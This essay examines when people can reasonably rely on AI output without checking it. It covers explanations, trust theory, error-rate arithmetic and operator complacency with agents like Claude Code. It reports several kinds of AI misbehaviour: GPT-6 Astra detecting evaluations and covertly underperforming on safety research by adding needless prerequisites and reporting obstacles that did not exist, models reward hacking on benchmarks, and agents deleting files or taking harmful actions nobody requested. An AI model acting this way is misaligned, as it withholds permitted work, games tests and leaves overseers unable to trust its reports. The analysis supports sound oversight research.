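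People tend to follow an AI system's stated confidence whether or not it reflects accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues balanced the claims so that the system's certainty was no guide to its accuracy, but participants had no way of knowing this. They used its verdict 63 per cent of the time when its certainty was high and 47 per cent when it was low. The effect may also outlast the task. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgment moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed there after the system was removed.

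Confidence scores may work better if software acts on them. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the score on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5 per cent if software had used the AI's answer whenever the AI gave its top option a much higher probability than the next, and the student's answer otherwise. When students saw the probabilities and decided for themselves, the score was 60.5 per cent. The researchers made this calculation afterwards from the same students' answers, so the rule still needs to be tested on new puzzles.

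### Why explanations often fail, and when they help

One reason may be that people take an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. The clearest evidence comes from the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, where longer explanations made people more confident but no more discerning. The quiz players' preference for quotations and the fact-checkers' respect for statistics also support this. But explanations must do more than make people compliant, because the students who read ChatGPT-5's reasons corrected more of its errors.

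Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the experiments with beer reviews and logic questions, offer another account in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't. Highlighted words show which parts of a review influenced the model, but the reader still has to read the rest to find out whether the reviewer liked the beer. Similarly, the $350,000 per bathroom shows how the model arrived at a price, but not whether anyone would pay it.

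This account fits the evidence better. When an explanation in the quiz cited a clue, players could compare that clue with the question in front of them. People can also check an argument about an LSAT question against the passage, but they have to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes had trouble even counting the shapes, and the researchers had to supply the numbers for some puzzles.

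The expert-written LSAT explanations are harder to account for. Students could also check these against the passage, but they did much worse with them than with ChatGPT-5's. Cohen and colleagues took them from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, where one of the researchers limited each to two sentences and wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. Short arguments that sound equally confident for right and wrong answers may give readers little to check. Neither study tested this possibility against others, such as ChatGPT-5 writing better explanations.

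Checking an explanation also depends on what the reader knows. The quiz players had years of experience and could often tell whether a clue fitted an answer. The people who judged specialist questions for Steyvers and colleagues mostly could not, so they had to guess even when given a detailed argument. Even when people could check an explanation, doing so may take more effort than they are willing to make. Koch cites work by von Zahn and colleagues, who found that explanations helped people judge when to hand a task to the AI if they made it easy to see how the person's reasoning differed from the model's.

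For the loan officer, "limited capacity to repay" is therefore a poor explanation, even if it is true. The income figure the model used is a better one, because she can check it against a payslip. But the model may have the right income and still miss something else, such as a signed contract that will double the bakery's sales. An accurate explanation won't mention the contract, because it lists only the facts the model used. The model of apartment prices failed in the same way, because it left out the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. In that case, a note that drew people's attention back to the apartment helped.

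## When is it reasonable to rely on a model without inspecting it?

An explanation helps the loan officer mainly when she compares it with something else, such as a payslip, and that takes time. With forty files to finish, she can't do this for every score, so she will have to accept some as they stand, much as she accepts a credit bureau's report without visiting the bureau. Whether this is reasonable depends on how often the model is wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how likely she would be to find it.

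### Depending on experts

Philosophers asked this question about human experts long before they asked it about AI. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists some of his own beliefs for which he has no evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson who can't judge a claim has good reason to accept it if they have good reason to think that an expert has made the inquiries needed to judge it.

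Hardwig also thinks it can be irrational to insist on judging for oneself. Someone who did so on every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred. Even scientists can't avoid deferring. He describes a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number.

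By this argument, the officer doesn't have to examine the credit model if she has good reason to believe that competent people have tested it. But Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer when the expert has a stake in the answer or isn't acting in good faith, and to suspend judgment when the best experts disagree. A vendor has a stake in its own product, and Epic's figures for its first sepsis model were much better than those from independent tests. A test by the bank or an outsider therefore gives the officer a better reason to rely on a model than the vendor's claims do.

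Hardwig's critics accept that people depend on experts, but dispute how blind that dependence has to be. Hardwig claims that a layperson's reasons for believing an expert are not evidence for what the expert says. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, argues that dropping this claim avoids its paradoxical consequences and leaves the rest of Hardwig's argument intact. Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), notes that Hardwig later described trust as "at least partially blind" but then wrote as if it were simply blind. Goldman is more optimistic, because someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse takes place. The officer can judge the model similarly if the bank tells her which of her past borrowers defaulted.

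Relying on a model also differs from relying on the experts Hardwig had in mind, because his chain of deference ends with a person who has the evidence and can answer questions about it. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that this account of trust between people is hard to apply once scientists depend on AI systems that nobody can follow in detail. The vendor's engineers may know how often their model is right without knowing why it gave this applicant 18 per cent.

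### Relying on a process that works

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that knowing a process is reliable can be enough to justify relying on its results. They wrote about computer simulations, which carry out far more steps than any person could check. Their theory, *computational reliabilism*, adapts Goldman's older idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso makes it likely that the next cup will be good too only if the machine is reliable; otherwise, the good cup was luck.

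Durán and Formanek describe four grounds for thinking a simulation reliable:

- **Verification and validation.** The software solves its equations correctly, and its results match measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness.** Models that differ in their structure give the same result.
- **Track record.** Similar methods have succeeded or failed in the past.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists vouch for the simulation, though this is weak support on its own.

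Goldman's theory requires only that a process be reliable, whether or not anyone can show that it is. Durán and Formanek also require a researcher who relies on a method of testing to be able to give reasons for thinking the method reliable. Those reasons need support in turn, and Durán and Formanek concede that they can't say where the chain of reasons ends. This is less of a problem for a bank than for someone simulating the climate of 2100, because the bank can eventually check its predictions against whether the borrowers it accepted repaid or defaulted.

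The theory is also harder to apply to a credit model than to a simulation. Verification compares a program with the equations it is supposed to solve, and there is no accepted equation for whether a borrower will default. Durán has since extended the theory to other kinds of algorithm, but when a model has learned its rules from data, most of the evidence that it is reliable has to come from validation and its track record.

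*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* points out that responsible users can't just assume a system's results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. Computational reliabilism doesn't settle how much to risk on a result. If a process is right 98 per cent of the time, a user may be justified in believing its next answer but not in betting $100,000 on it.

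### Trust as reliance without monitoring

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) treat trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. This is narrower than Lee and See's definition, which treats trust purely as an attitude. Ferrario and Loi consider trust well founded if the system is trustworthy, the user has good reason to believe it is, and she monitors it less because of that belief. They illustrate this with four doctors who use a medical AI system.

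| | Checks little | Checks a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Has good reason to think the system trustworthy** | A trained doctor who has learned its patterns of error | A careful doctor who finds it useful but wants to catch obvious errors |
| **Has no good reason to think so** | An enthusiast who likes its interface or has heard colleagues praise it | A newcomer who has never used it |

Only the trained doctor has well-founded trust of this kind. The enthusiast behaves the same way, so a hospital couldn't tell the two apart by counting their checks. A doctor who skips checks only because her hospital gives her no choice doesn't have it either, even if she correctly believes the system is good. The same would apply to a loan officer who skips checks only because he has too many files.

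Ferrario and Loi conclude that examining an explanation is a form of monitoring, so a user who does it is not relying on the system without monitoring it. To justify checking less, she needs evidence that the system is reliable, such as test results. They think it would be a mistake to check an explainable model less than a black box that had succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases.

An explanation may still make the doctor and the system more reliable as a pair. Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI system about a skin lesion. He looks at a map of the pixels that most influenced the system, sees that they are far from the lesion, and follows his own judgment. His patient then has reason to trust the pair, partly because the doctor does not fully trust the system.

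This only works if explanations help doctors catch errors. Ferrario and Loi argue from general principles and call for experiments, but the experimental results so far are not encouraging. Jabbour and colleagues found that showing clinicians similar maps did not significantly reduce the harm that biased models did to the clinicians' diagnoses.

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI*, which builds on this work, argues that explanations are useful to someone who questions them, but trust involves being inclined to stop asking questions. A doctor who trusts the system may therefore be the least likely to notice that the important pixels are in the wrong place. The paper suggests giving the two tasks to different people. In a bank, the officer could accept most scores while a colleague with no deadline examined a sample.

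### Observing behaviour instead of internals

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI: Interpretability is not necessary or sufficient*, goes further in defending black boxes. Shen uses "interpretability" for an understanding of a model's inner workings, which NIST would call explainability. The argument has four steps:

1. To trust a model is to expect it to fulfil a "contract", which specifies the task, the kinds of case it will meet and what counts as success.
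2. Whether it fulfils the contract depends only on its behaviour.
3. Anyone who can run the model at will can observe its behaviour on any cases they choose.
4. They can therefore evaluate its trustworthiness without looking inside it.

Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Shen also cites heart patients who check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker and gradually learn to trust the device. Inspecting a system is often not enough to justify relying on it. Programmers test complex software even after reading every line, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users about a program that he had "only proved" correct, not tried.

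The argument is sound in principle, but the officer can't run the credit model at will. She sees one score per applicant. She has to rely on someone who can run it, so Hardwig's questions about that person's competence and motives apply again.

Testing can also take enormous effort, as Shen acknowledges, and inspecting a model's internals may reveal a weakness sooner. Shen gives the example of an image model that recognises "chocolate sauce" by looking for spoons. Someone who knows this can predict that it will fail on a jar of sauce without a spoon beside it. Thousands of test photographs would not expose the fault if they all contained spoons.

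A more serious problem is that a language model may behave differently in tests and in real use. Shen treats a model as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input, if we count any random numbers it uses as part of the input. But a fixed function can still behave differently if something in the input distinguishes tests from real use. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can detect when someone is evaluating it, and that this greatly reduced the value of tests by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. Studying the internals of such a model may be worth the effort. This is much less of a worry for a credit model that receives only incomes and payment records.

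### What a check is worth

These arguments concern whether the officer may rely on the model in general. To decide whether to check the next file, she has to compare the cost of checking with the benefit. A check pays if

cost of the check < p × d × L

A check is worth p × d × L, where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check would catch the error, and L is the loss the officer would avoid by catching it. If p is 2 per cent, d is 0.5 and L is $1,000, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $10. If the officer's time costs $48 an hour, a ten-minute check is worth doing because it costs $8, but a fifteen-minute check isn't because it costs $12.

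An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 80 per cent of applicants are salaried and the model is wrong about 0.5 per cent of them, while the rest are self-employed and it is wrong about 8 per cent. The overall error rate is still 2 per cent, but a check is worth $2.50 for a salaried applicant and $40 for a self-employed one. If each check costs $8, checking everyone gains the bank an average of $2 per applicant. Checking only the self-employed takes a fifth as many checks and raises the average gain across all applicants to $6.40.

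The formula leaves out the harm that checking can do. If each check carries a 1 per cent chance that the officer will override a correct score and lose a customer worth $300, the value of checking falls by about $3 per case. The 0.5 used for d may also be too high, because people miss many of the errors they are supposed to catch.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of doing so. In five experiments, 731 people worked on mazes with a simulated AI that suggested an exit and was sometimes wrong. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the size of the reward all affected how often people accepted wrong suggestions. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the suggested exit from a hard maze much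 easier to check. The researchers suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because those explanations did not make checking easy enough.

The maze experiments show that people respond to effort and reward, but not that they weigh them correctly. Also, anyone with enough patience can verify the way out of a maze, which isn't true of a credit score.

Higher stakes may not make people better at catching an AI's errors when those errors are hard to find. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) analysed the results of 52 people who diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of imaginary creatures, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One group read that the disease was mild and could earn a £1.50 bonus; the other read that it was life-threatening and could earn £4.50. With the AI's advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis than the low-stakes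 group but was wrong more often when the AI was wrong.

The study was small, and the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance when Johnson counted only the cases where people had been right before they saw the AI's wrong advice. The result is at least consistent with the formula, in which a larger loss makes a check more valuable only if the person has some chance of finding the error (d > 0).

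### What a clean record proves

The officer rarely knows the model's true error rate, p. She may know only that the model has been through n trials without a failure. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set an upper bound for p by finding the error rate that would make this chance 5 per cent. For large n, the bound is about 3/n.

After 300 trials without an error, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is therefore 1 per cent. The table shows how much a check would be worth if the error rate were 1 per cent and d were 0.5.

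| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the error rate | Value of a check if L is $1,000 | Value of a check if L is $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | $5 | $500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $0.50 | $50 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | $0.10 | $10 |

Suppose a check costs $8 and catches half of a model's mistakes. If the model has completed 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 per cent. At that rate, when a mistake costs $1,000, the check saves an average of $5 per use, so it is reasonable to skip it. When a mistake costs $100,000, the check could save as much as $500 per use, and that figure doesn't fall to $10 until the model has completed 15,000 trials without a failure. One failure among the first 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

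The real error rate may be far below this bound. Someone who initially considered every error rate equally likely would, after 300 trials without an error, put the chance of an error on the next trial at 1 in 302. The check on the $100,000 decision would then be worth about $166, still much more than ten minutes of the officer's time.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability when people miss failures. If people notice only half of a model's errors, 300 trials in which nobody noticed one give an upper bound of 2 per cent on its error rate, instead of 1 per cent. For a credit model, a single default doesn't count as a failure, so the bank has to compare predicted and actual default rates over many loans.

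### The Swedish mammography trial

Researchers have directly measured the outcomes of relying on AI in breast cancer screening. Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial in *The Lancet* in January 2026, under the title *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Most mammograms went to a single radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two.

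Radiologists using the AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown 44 per cent fewer readings with the AI. Doctors diagnosed cancer between screenings in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This rate matters because it includes cancers that the screening missed. It was 12 per cent lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a range from 35 per cent fewer such cancers to 18 per cent more.

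The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI-supported method finds more cancers at screening without leaving many more to appear later. Nobody had to know how the neural network recognises a tumour to establish this. The clinics relied on the system to decide which mammograms could do without a second reader, and the trial measured the outcomes. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the results don't support letting the AI read them alone.

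### Changed conditions and shared errors

A good record supports reliance only under conditions like those that produced it. Shen describes early medical models that did well on data from one hospital, which led researchers to conclude wrongly that they would do well at another. Johnson built a similar change into the experiment with the imaginary creatures. The model correctly diagnosed 90 per cent of the creatures in pictures like those in its training data, but 69 per cent when their posture varied more widely. For the bank, the change might be a recession, a new type of customer or an update from the vendor. After an update, the count of clean trials restarts at zero unless the bank runs its old cases through the new version.

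The 3/n rule also requires independent trials. Three hundred loans from one prosperous year don't meet this condition, because the same strong economy helped all the borrowers repay. Even if every loan was sound, the sample could reveal very little about how the model will do in a recession.

Errors can be linked across users as well as over time. Suppose the bank makes 1,000 loans and loses $1,000 on each one that the model gets wrong. If each score has an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the bank can expect about 20 errors, or a loss of about $20,000, and will almost never see more than 40 errors. If instead there is a 2 per cent chance that a faulty update has spoiled all 1,000 scores, the expected loss is still $20,000, but the bank could lose $1 million at once.

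Checking is worth far more in the second case, because an officer who finds the fault in one file has found it in all of them. If the bank can still act on the discovery before lending, a single check with a d of 0.5 is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. An officer who thought only about her own file would value it at $10 and might not bother. If a hundred banks use the same model, each may leave the checking to the others. An applicant whom the model wrongly scores as a bad risk could then be unable to borrow from any of them, whereas a hundred human officers are unlikely to all make the same mistake about the same person.

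### Behaviour that varies with the task

A general-purpose AI system's good record on one task may not carry over even to a very similar one. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on safety research. The company said in its report of 4 November, quoted in the newsletter thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, that the model added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report by IT之家, one researcher made no progress for days on a project to evaluate sabotage by AI models, then advanced quickly after switching to a different model.

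OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the other. Sol did about equally well on both.

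Open refusals explain little of the gap. IT之家 reports that a difference of 5 percentage points remained when OpenAI left them out. It shrank to 0.75 points when the researchers also left out every case in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50 per cent larger. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was deliberately obstructing safety research. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation but has not established the cause.

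In this case, changing names and comments was enough to alter GPT-6 Astra's performance. A researcher who had relied on the model for months of ordinary programming would not have expected this from its good record, and she could easily have concluded that her idea didn't work. The error rate in the formula therefore has to be the rate for the kind of task at hand.

AI agents also differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December that includes a test of "reward hacking", in which a model obtains a good score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports cheating rates over 25 scenarios of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for each of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

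Even low rates of cheating matter for an agent that works all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. If an agent cheats on 0.8 per cent of them, independently each time, it has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1 per cent, the chance is over 98 per cent.

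These rates can differ from one set of tasks to another. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate among the models the article lists, at 11 per cent, almost three times its rate in Gray Swan's test. A bank could use such figures to choose between models, but not as the value of p for its own work.

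Cheating also makes a clean record less informative. Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model may appear able to complete a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. The news site CyberScoop reports that the institute found no relation between capability and the tendency to cheat, so a bank can't assume that a more capable model will be more honest. Asking the model is a poor check, because when users challenged models about breaking the rules, fewer than half of their answers called it wrong.

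Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to confirm applicants' incomes and counts a file as complete when the agent ticks a box. Three hundred ticked boxes would not show that the agent had opened a single payslip. To estimate the agent's error rate, the bank would have to pick some of those files at random and have a person compare the incomes with the payslips.

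## Do operators stop checking, and why?

Suppose the bank asks the loan officer to compare those incomes with the payslips. In the first week she opens every payslip and finds that the agent has recorded every income correctly. By the third month she may only glance at the payslips, or mark files as checked without opening them. Engineers and psychologists studied this problem in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits long before AI agents existed.

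### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In an automated plant, a control system keeps temperatures and flows on target while an operator watches for faults. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people are badly suited to this job. Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators tend not to monitor equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. A classic way to keep them alert was to make them write readings in a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The officer could likewise tick "income checked" without paying attention to the income figure.

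Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in automating a decision because the computer makes it better than the operator, then asking the operator to confirm that the computer is right. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. An officer who sees a risk of 18 per cent, but not how the model reached it, has the same difficulty.

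Operators who rarely control a plant by hand also get worse at it, and they have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had learned the work manually, and that later operators would lack this knowledge. An officer who has spent ten years reading payslips may quickly spot an odd one that a new colleague who has only ever confirmed the agent's figures might miss.

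Bainbridge's argument draws on other people's studies and includes examples of operators who relied too little on automation. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. In one study, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency (monitoring a machine too little) and automation bias, two problems that researchers had usually studied separately. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices.

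On this account, complacency is a way of rationing attention. A pilot who is talking to air traffic control has to neglect something, and will tend to neglect an instrument that has been right for a thousand hours. On most flights this does no harm. The loan officer will probably check the agent's work least on her busiest days, whether or not the agent has become more reliable.

### What approval rates show

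Programmers who use AI agents now have a similar job. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

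Anthropic sees the 97 per cent as a sign that many users click without reading, though it accepts that most of the requests are probably safe. The figure alone can't establish this. If five requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected only to danger would approve 99.5 per cent of them, close to the 100 per cent approved by someone who read nothing. The contrast with plans is also partly due to what users are reviewing. A user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or misses the point of the task, but a command that lists the files in a folder gives them little reason to object. The 39 per cent does show that users are willing to read and object when asked about the whole job.

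Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

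The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic compared them with its "auto mode", in which software reviews each action in the user's place. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected the command** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

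The testers would have added very little to the software, since they stopped only six of the 116 commands that it allowed.

The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. In the formula for the value of a check, a reviewer who catches 5 per cent of errors is worth a tenth as much as one who catches half. But even early on, testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the failure. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work.

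There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic published them to justify making auto mode the default, and it also promotes auto mode as a way for programmers to get more done. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a careless approval couldn't destroy their own work, and people may check more carefully when it could. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. On the other hand, knowing about the evaluation could have made the testers more careful than they would be in their usual work.

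Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among those where users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4 per cent did. However, users chose which mode to work in, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest jobs.

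People working on their own projects may well catch more than 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. But even if they caught three times as many, they would still approve most of them.

### Complacency or a better way to supervise?

Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

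People let AI agents run without any manual approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did this with Claude in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.

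Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee Claude. New users approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic considers oversight effective when users can intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. Data from its own staff offer some support for this view. Between August and December, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

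The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted. That isn't necessarily a bad sign, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and many need no correction. The rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent presents a more serious problem, because new users can refuse a step they dislike at the prompt. If Anthropic didn't count those refusals as interruptions, part of the rise may be objections that users previously made by refusing. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, so the comparison between new and experienced users partly reflects who gave up.

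In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found a similar pattern. Sixty-five per cent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

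Interrupting therefore seems a good way to correct an agent that is gradually going off course, but it is a poor defence against a single command that deletes a folder, because the command can finish before anyone reacts. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public API, which other companies use to build on its models, were irreversible. An experienced user who stops approving each step loses protection mainly against those few actions.

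To intervene at the right moment, the user must also follow what the agent is doing. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, which exceeds the half-hour limit in Bainbridge's paper. However, that limit applied to displays on which very little happens, whereas an agent produces a stream of text. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this volume is the problem, because agents generate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. They add that long use of AI weakens the abilities people need to supervise it.

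This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a language model. Still, it identifies the weak point in Anthropic's interpretation, which is that a higher rate of interruption doesn't show that experienced users interrupt at the right times. To find out, researchers would have to plant mistakes in the sessions of experienced users who approve everything automatically, and count how many the users stop.

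### The reasons developers give

People who approve commands without reading them may still check the finished product carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these developers, 61 per cent often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

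One type out of seven is a low threshold, and people were more careful with some types than others. Of those who rated the item, 21 per cent often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36 per cent for access to the internet and connected tools. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for careless approvals, because a command that leaks a password may leave no trace in the code.

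Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who weren't. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For six of the seven types of action, developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving without close review more often than other developers. The survey can't show what caused these differences, but it gives a bank little reason to expect that warning people about past failures would be enough to make them check closely.

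In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people more directly about their reasons, interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying another 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring because the agent kept asking for similar ones. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a time-saving tool. A third interviewee said that for a job due in three hours, they would read nothing, test the result and deliver it if it worked.

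Supervising agents is tiring, even when they save work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 per cent of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63 per cent rated at least half of ten listed supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Understanding code they had not written was among the most demanding.

People also reported being more careful with some requests than others. In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 82.2 per cent said they were more willing to grant permission when the agent was working in an isolated environment. This would be a sensible way to ration attention, but Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to doubt that people do it as well as they think. Testers approved 86 per cent of the commands in that experiment,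 even though the commands were clearly dangerous.

Sometimes reading the approval prompt wouldn't help. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. They identified inadequate user review as a cause in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, which programmers call "YOLO mode", and in 31 the prompt had not told the user enough. A few reports involved both.

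A prompt shows the command, but often not what the command will do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. A conscientious user could read the prompt carefully and still not know what that code does. This is close to what Bainbridge called an impossible task, and it would be unfair to call such a user complacent. An officer whose screen showed only "income verified: approve?" would be in the same position.

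These reports show how a reasonable shortcut can stay in place too long. One user switched off an agent's protection against deleting files so that it could clear up some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. Much of the blame also lies with the model, whose mistakes contributed to 168 of the 290 cases, and with the software around it, whose weaknesses contributed to 218. The reports can't show how often agents cause damage, because people seldom post when nothing goes wrong.

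Opaque prompts can't be the whole explanation, since the testers also missed commands that were plainly dangerous. But opaque prompts may have contributed to those misses too, because someone who has learned that most prompts contain nothing useful has little reason to read the next one.

### Less review, but no higher share of reversals

If people check less and more errors get through, the damage should eventually appear. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for it among 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early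 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

The number of reviewers grew much more slowly, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The company relied increasingly on AI to review the code.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

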